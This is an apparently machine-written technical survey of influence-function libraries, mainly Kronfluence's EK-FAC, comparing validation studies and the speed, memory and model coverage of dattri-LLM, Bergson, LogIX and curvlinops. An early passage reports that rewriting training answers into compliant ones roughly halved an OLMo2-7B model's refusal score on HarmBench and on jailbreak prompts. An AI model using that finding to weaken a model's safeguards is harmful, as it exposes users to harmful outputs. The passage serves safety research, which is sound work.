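On OLMo2-1B, rewriting the training examples picked by EK-FAC had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those picked by the gradient dot product, by training loss, or by a probe of how the model represents unanswerable questions. Picking examples by the absolute value of their EK-FAC score also worked well. Many examples at both ends of the ranking concerned unanswerable questions, and some of them gave an answer where abstaining would have been appropriate. EK-FAC was therefore good at finding examples relevant to abstention,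 even though the sign of the score was a poor guide to what deleting an example or giving it extra weight would do.

The team repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. Replacing the answers in the supposedly helpful examples with statements of compliance cut the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.84 to 0.42. Doing the same to random examples cut it to 0.63, while deleting examples or giving them extra weight left it between 0.81 and 0.86. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples cut the score from 0.79 to 0.35, almost as much as rewriting the supposedly helpful ones, which cut it to 0.33. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on 1,600 compliant answers, regardless of which examples contain them.

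### Removing the evidence for a grammatical rule

Deletion had a clear effect in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the October 2026 grammar study, which used Kronfluence 1.0.1. The researchers trained five 67-million-parameter language models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, they scored how strongly each training sentence supported the model's preference for a correct sentence over an almost identical incorrect one. They divided each score by the size of that training sentence's gradient, measured with the curvature matrix, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

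Next, they set aside the sentences that their filters identified as containing the phenomenon. They removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained and retrained each model from the same starting parameters, with the same data order. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy on sentence pairs not used for scoring fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The additional drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

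Two further comparisons suggest that the scores reflect more than shared vocabulary or how useful a sentence is in general. Removing the 60,000 sentences worded most like the queries had little effect on most phenomena. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon reduced accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon, but by only 0.3 on the others.

Deletion worked in the grammar study but not in the abstention study. Both removed about 2.5% of their training data, so the size of the cut does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the grammar models were trained only on the corpus under study, while the abstention models had already learned a great deal in pretraining and were fine-tuned for a single pass over the data.

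The grammar study tested groups of sentences, and its team cautions that the results do not show that the scores predict the size of a retraining effect. Even this test required 270 retrained models. Training these and the five original models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, compared with 190 on a different type of GPU for fitting the factors and computing the scores.

The study compared Fisher matrices computed with observed and sampled labels for only one phenomenon, using 500,000 sentences and factors fitted on 8,192 of them. The rank correlation was 0.998, and the two top-60,000 lists overlapped by 97%. However, 60,000 sentences are the top 12% of that sample, which makes a high overlap easier to achieve than with the top 2.5% used in the main experiment.

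### Comparing predicted and measured effects

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions more directly. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and measure the loss on a query. For query $q$ and subset $S_j$, the predicted benefit is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in the subset:

$$p_j=\sum_{m\in S_j}\text{score}(m,q)$$

If $y_j$ is the measured loss with its sign reversed, the LDS for $n$ subsets is the rank correlation

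$$\text{LDS}(q)=\text{Spearman}\big((p_1,\ldots,p_n),(y_1,\ldots,y_n)\big)$$

which researchers usually average over many queries. Suppose four training examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. A subset with the first and second has a predicted benefit of 4, one with the first and fourth has 1, and one with the third and fourth has −2. The LDS is 1 if the retrained models' losses follow this order, with the lowest loss for the first subset, whatever the exact values. An LDS of 0 means that the predicted and measured orders are unrelated.

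Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update in the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

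MAGIC gives each training example a weight and calculates how the query's loss depends on it by backpropagating through the whole training run. It needs the intermediate states of that run, so it cannot analyse a model from its final weights alone. SOURCE, which Bae also helped develop, approximates this calculation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. TrackStar works from a single checkpoint. It compresses the gradients with random projections, corrects them with a curvature matrix estimated from the compressed gradients, and scales them to equal length so that large gradients do not dominate.

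EK-FAC's score is well above zero (95% confidence interval ±0.015), but EK-FAC is a weak predictor. Its predictions explain about 9% of the variation in the measured losses (Pearson correlation 0.295). Random differences between retrained models cannot explain most of the shortfall, because they would also have kept MAGIC from reaching 0.983.

Another test, leave-one-out replay, repeats a training run with one example removed and everything else unchanged. Researchers then compare the change in the query's loss with the change the influence score predicted. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports replay results for full EK-FAC of 0.664 on GPT-2, 0.434 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.402 on OLMo-3-7B. The larger models have lower results, but three models from different families are too few to show that size is the cause.

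These figures are not directly comparable with the LDS results. Replay measures the effect of removing one example, whereas the LDS adds up the scores of many examples and measures how well the totals rank the retrained models. Small errors in individual scores can accumulate in the totals. Training settings and the choice of queries also affect both measures. The gap between 0.664 and 0.257 on GPT-2 therefore does not show that either library's version of EK-FAC is more accurate.

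Both teams tested their own EK-FAC code. Their results are evidence about the method, and would not reveal a fault in Kronfluence's implementation.

Evidence from 2025 indicates that EK-FAC is less accurate on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each example's gradient is a sum over positions. This makes the Kronecker approximation harder to justify than in a layer that uses its weights once per example.

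### Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant

*Under the Influence*, the controlled evaluation from November 2026, tested whether influence methods find relevant texts, which a method can do even if it predicts retraining poorly. The tests used GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical phenomenon or fact, the team trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since these most plausibly depended on the removed sentences. To isolate the phenomenon or fact, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version of a test sentence and on an incorrect one. They then counted how many of the removed sentences ranked in the top ten for each question.

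For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten results were relevant for sentences such as "There are few cars", but no more than 30% were relevant for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Models trained on less text did much better on reflexive pronouns. For facts, at most 35% of the results were relevant with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, while TrackStar did best on facts. A standard keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, but it did no better than the best influence method on the other phenomena or on facts.

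Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The test is also less decisive for facts, because removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points. The models had evidently learned many of them from other text.

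The evaluation used K-FAC on compressed gradients and one training run per condition, so its percentages may not apply to Kronfluence's uncompressed EK-FAC.

### Local response or retraining outcome

Defenders of influence functions reply that retraining is the wrong standard. The scores estimate the trained model's local response to a small change in one example's weight, while deleting 1,600 examples and retraining is a much larger change.

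The results of *From Reweighting to Rewriting* are consistent with this reply but do not confirm it. Deleting examples or doubling their weights would have weak and inconsistent effects either if the scores described only a local response or if EK-FAC estimated that response badly. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the selected examples slightly more weight in the finished model and measuring the change, which the study did not do.

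The success of rewriting also does not confirm the original scores, because a new answer gives the example a new gradient. The team recalculated the scores after replacing the original answers with abstentions, keeping the model and curvature matrix fixed. The scores rose, and those of the supposedly harmful examples changed from negative to positive, in line with the increase in abstention after retraining. This supports using influence scores to judge the likely direction of a rewrite's effect, but it does not show that they predict the effect of deleting the original example.

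MAGIC's result also weakens the reply. MAGIC also calculates a local response, the change in the query's loss when an example's weight changes slightly, yet it predicted the outcomes of retraining almost perfectly in the GPT-2 test. So using small changes in weight to predict large ones does not explain EK-FAC's low score, at least in that setting. The more likely cause is that EK-FAC uses only the final model and an approximate curvature matrix, whereas MAGIC follows each example's effect through every later update.

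## Speed, memory and model coverage compared with other libraries

Memory limits the size of model that Kronfluence can analyse, because EK-FAC's factors are larger than the weights they describe. One feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, connects 4,096 units to 14,336 and has 58.7 million weights. Its exact curvature block would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this block with two eigenvector matrices, of 16.8 million and 205.5 million numbers, and 58.7 million eigenvalues. These add up to 281 million numbers, about 4.8 times the number of weights. Kronfluence also saves $A$ and $S$, which raises the total to 503 million.

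If one side of a layer's weight matrix is $r$ times as long as the other, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues contain $r+1+1/r$ times as many numbers as the weights, or three times as many for a square layer. Llama-3-8B has 96 feed-forward matrices, and their eigenvectors and eigenvalues would take up 108 GB in 32-bit precision, more than an 80 GB A100 GPU can hold.

### Speed in the dattri-LLM benchmark

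In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared their own library, dattri-LLM, with Kronfluence, Bergson and LogIX. They used Qwen language models and four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. For models of up to 32 billion parameters, each run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens against one query, using the largest batch that fitted in memory. The table shows how many sequences each library processed per second with EK-FAC.

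| Library | Size of factors | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Projected | 337 | 174 | 116 | 83.9 | 38.6 | 16.1 |
| LogIX | Projected | 49.9 | 37.5 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Kronfluence | Full | 8.3 | 2.3 | 1 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Bergson | Full | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.5 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The two fastest libraries used random projection, which multiplies a layer's inputs and output gradients by random matrices to reduce each to 64 numbers. Both curvature matrices are then 64 by 64, however wide the layer is, and their eigendecompositions take almost no time. Kronfluence does not support random projection. It was nearly three times as fast as Bergson, which also used full-size curvature matrices, on the smallest model and equally fast at three billion parameters, but only Bergson completed the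 run at seven billion.

The timings also include fitting the factors, which can make up a large share of the time in a run of only 512 sequences. On the three-billion-parameter model, Kronfluence took about 512 seconds with EK-FAC and 8 seconds with the gradient dot product. Most of the difference is probably fitting, which a researcher does once. Scoring a million sequences at the gradient dot product's rate of 64 per second would take 4.3 hours, and fitting on the same small sample would add about eight minutes. dattri-LLM's corresponding rate was 186 per second, so its advantage in a long run would be closer to threefold than to the 116-fold gap in the table.

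Liu and colleagues also compared the libraries without projection and with equal training batches. They scored 1,024 sequences on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, using one A40 GPU and 32-bit precision. LogIX ran out of memory, and the other libraries gave these results for EK-FAC.

| Library | Time, 1 query | Memory, 1 query | Time, 16 queries | Memory, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
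| dattri-LLM | 223 s | 21 GB | 230 s | 38 GB |
| Bergson | 278 s | 27 GB | 461 s | 44 GB |
| Kronfluence | 347 s | 15 GB | 360 s | 28 GB |

Kronfluence was the slowest with one query and faster than Bergson with 16, but it used the least memory in both tests. For someone with a single modest GPU, the lower memory use could matter more than the extra two minutes.

Projection reduced dattri-LLM's time for one query from 223 to 58 seconds, but it can reduce accuracy. In the leave-one-out replay tests, projected EK-FAC did slightly better than the full version on GPT-2 and slightly worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On OLMo-3-7B, projection lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303 and the time for 64 queries from 57 minutes to two. Full-size factors may be worth the extra time on larger models, though results from one model at that scale are weak evidence.

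### How large a model fits

The failure at seven billion parameters conflicts with other reports, so it does not mark a fixed limit. Quirke and colleagues, who develop Bergson, published a comparison in June 2026 in which Kronfluence completed an EK-FAC analysis of a 14-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. Bergson reached the same size. In Kronfluence's README, Bae gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct as an example of a supported model. The benchmark-contamination and abstention studies both ran Kronfluence on seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 models.

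Total GPU memory explains little of the conflict, since eight 80 GB A100s have 640 GB and four H200s have 564 GB. The amount each GPU must hold probably matters more. For Qwen2.5-3B, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues take about 69 GB in 32-bit precision, and the weights take about 6 GB in 16-bit. Liu and colleagues measured 73.7 GB on one H200 with a batch size of one, which suggests that the run kept all the factors in memory at once.

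The same calculation gives 160 GB of factors for Qwen2.5-7B, more than one H200 can hold. Four H200s could easily hold that amount between them, so the failure would make sense if FSDP split the model's weights across the GPUs but left a full copy of the factors on each.

A 14-billion-parameter model would then have failed on the A100s too, unless the settings were different. Qwen2.5-14B's factors take about 209 GB in 32-bit precision, or 104 GB in 16-bit. Quirke and colleagues most likely split the layers into partitions, though tracking fewer layers would also have helped. They do not report the precision, sequence length, partitions or name of the 14-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues mention no partitions for Kronfluence. Repeating the failed Qwen2.5-7B run with the layers partitioned would test this explanation.

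Parameter count also predicts the memory required poorly. Qwen2.5-14B has nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, but its factors are only about 30% larger because its feed-forward layers are narrower (13,824 units instead of 18,944).

The two comparisons also disagree about the gradient dot product, which uses no factors. Quirke and colleagues completed it with Kronfluence on a model with 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues got no further than seven billion in their four-GPU speed test, although they completed 14 billion on a single H200 with a batch size of one and fewer training sequences. The comparisons must therefore have differed in something besides how factors were handled, perhaps in the precision or storage of the query gradients.

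Both comparisons come from developers of competing libraries, who probably know how to tune their own software better than someone else's. The completed 14-billion-parameter run is still good evidence that Kronfluence can handle a model of that size. The failed run shows only that one configuration did not work.

### Unsupported layers and methods

Kronfluence supports only linear and two-dimensional convolution layers. It excludes embedding layers, normalisation layers and other kinds of convolution, all of which dattri-LLM covers. Without embedding layers, a researcher cannot use Kronfluence to measure, for example, how much a training text affected the model by changing its representation of a rare word.

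A more serious gap is in support for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router network sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts. Older implementations store each expert as ordinary linear layers, which Kronfluence can track, but recent ones often fuse all the experts' weights into large shared tensors. Quirke and colleagues report that neither Kronfluence nor Bergson tracks the experts or the router in these layouts. An analysis could still score the attention layers, but it would leave out most of the model's parameters.

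Kronfluence also does not keep training gradients for later queries, so each new set of queries requires another pass through the training data. At the 64 sequences per second measured for the gradient dot product on Qwen2.5-3B, a pass through ten million sequences would take 43 hours. This makes the library awkward for exploratory work, where the answer to one query often suggests the next.

Storing the gradients is practical only if they are made much smaller. One full gradient for the tracked layers of Qwen2.5-3B takes about 5.5 GB in 16-bit precision, so 20,000 of them would fill about 110 TB. Projecting each layer's gradient to 64 by 64 numbers reduces this to about 2 MB per gradient, or 41 GB for all 20,000. Kronfluence has no random projection, so it also can't build a reusable store in the way that takes the least space.

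Kronfluence can compress query gradients through low-rank singular value decomposition, but it first builds them at full size. The training gradients and curvature factors keep their full dimensions. Quirke and colleagues refer to the low-rank option when they credit the library with gradient compression, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who mark dimension reduction as missing.

Other methods use information about training that Kronfluence does not. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, so a training example's raw gradient can differ substantially from the update it caused. Kronfluence does not correct for this. It also cannot combine checkpoints, so it supports neither SOURCE nor TracIn, which sums gradient dot products from different stages of training. The *Kronfluence* release notes for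 version 1.0.1 list SOURCE and a version of TracIn for Adam as future plans.

Quirke and colleagues found that `apply_fsdp`, Kronfluence's helper function for FSDP, fails if some parameters are frozen. Frozen parameters are common in fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They avoided the problem by using FSDP through Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running PyTorch on several devices.

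### Which library suits which job

LogIX is designed for running many queries against the same training data. It saves projected gradients, so later queries do not need another pass through the model. In the Kronfluence README, Bae, who also co-authored the LogIX paper, recommends LogIX for models larger than Llama-3-8B or for large numbers of queries. The README lists FSDP as a supported feature, but Liu and colleagues found that Kronfluence's current implementation could not split a model across GPUs. In their tests, Kronfluence kept a full copy of the model on each GPU and ran out of memory at 72 billion parameters.

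Bergson suits researchers who want to compare methods or who control the training run. It includes MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, and can store gradients on disk and search them with an approximate index. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* describes its curvature options, which include K-FAC, EK-FAC and a plain second-moment matrix of the gradients. According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC needs an estimated three to five training runs' worth of compute, compared with one or two for EK-FAC and TrackStar. MAGIC is therefore realistic for many fine-tuning runs, where its much better predictions of retraining results may justify the extra compute, but rarely for pretraining.

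Bergson can also analyse behaviour that has no ready-made loss. The user generates several answers to a prompt, and a judge model scores how strongly each shows the behaviour. Bergson then turns the scores into a reinforcement-learning loss and traces its gradient to the training data. Kronfluence has no built-in equivalent, so its users have to express the behaviour as a differentiable measurement.

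dattri-LLM has the strongest speed results and was the only library in its developers' benchmark to complete EK-FAC at 72 and 110 billion parameters. It can collect gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code, and it can act on them immediately. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and dropped the half of each batch that looked least useful for summarising dialogue. The model's final perplexity on the summarising task, a measure of prediction error, was 5.11, compared with 6.31 when it trained on everything. The paper gives a GitHub address for the code but also says that the official release will follow the paper's acceptance, so anyone planning to rely on the library should first check what is available.

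curvlinops serves people who want the curvature matrix itself, whether to study it or to build their own attribution method. Its EK-FAC code represents the approximation as a curvlinops linear operator, an object that multiplies vectors by the matrix without building it. Users have to write the code that collects training gradients and computes scores. The curvlinops source also restricts EK-FAC to two-dimensional model outputs. A language model's output has a third dimension for token position, which the user must flatten first.

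Kronfluence has had little visible development since the summer of 2024. In April 2026, its package listing still showed version 1.0.1, dated 17 July 2024, as the newest release. The listing gave the project an automated maintenance score of 5 out of 25 and reported no known security vulnerabilities. Releases are an incomplete measure of maintenance, because developers can fix code on GitHub without publishing a new package. The old release remains usable. The grammar study of October 2026 used version 1.0.1, and the abstention study used Kronfluence on Qwen3.5 and Gemma3, both newer than that release. On GitHub, Bae still directs users of *Simple Influence* to Kronfluence for production work, although that smaller library already includes SOURCE.

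Kronfluence 1.0.1 made the library's reciprocal calculations more precise, which is a good reason to upgrade from an earlier version. The release also fixed a bug in the factor calculation for an example based on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

Kronfluence is still a sensible choice for computing full-size EK-FAC scores on a finished model when the queries are known in advance and the important weights are in ordinary linear layers. This covers most fine-tuning studies on dense models of up to about eight billion parameters, especially those meant for comparison with Grosse and colleagues' work. At 14 billion parameters, it makes sense to test the memory settings on a small sample before reserving GPUs for the whole analysis.
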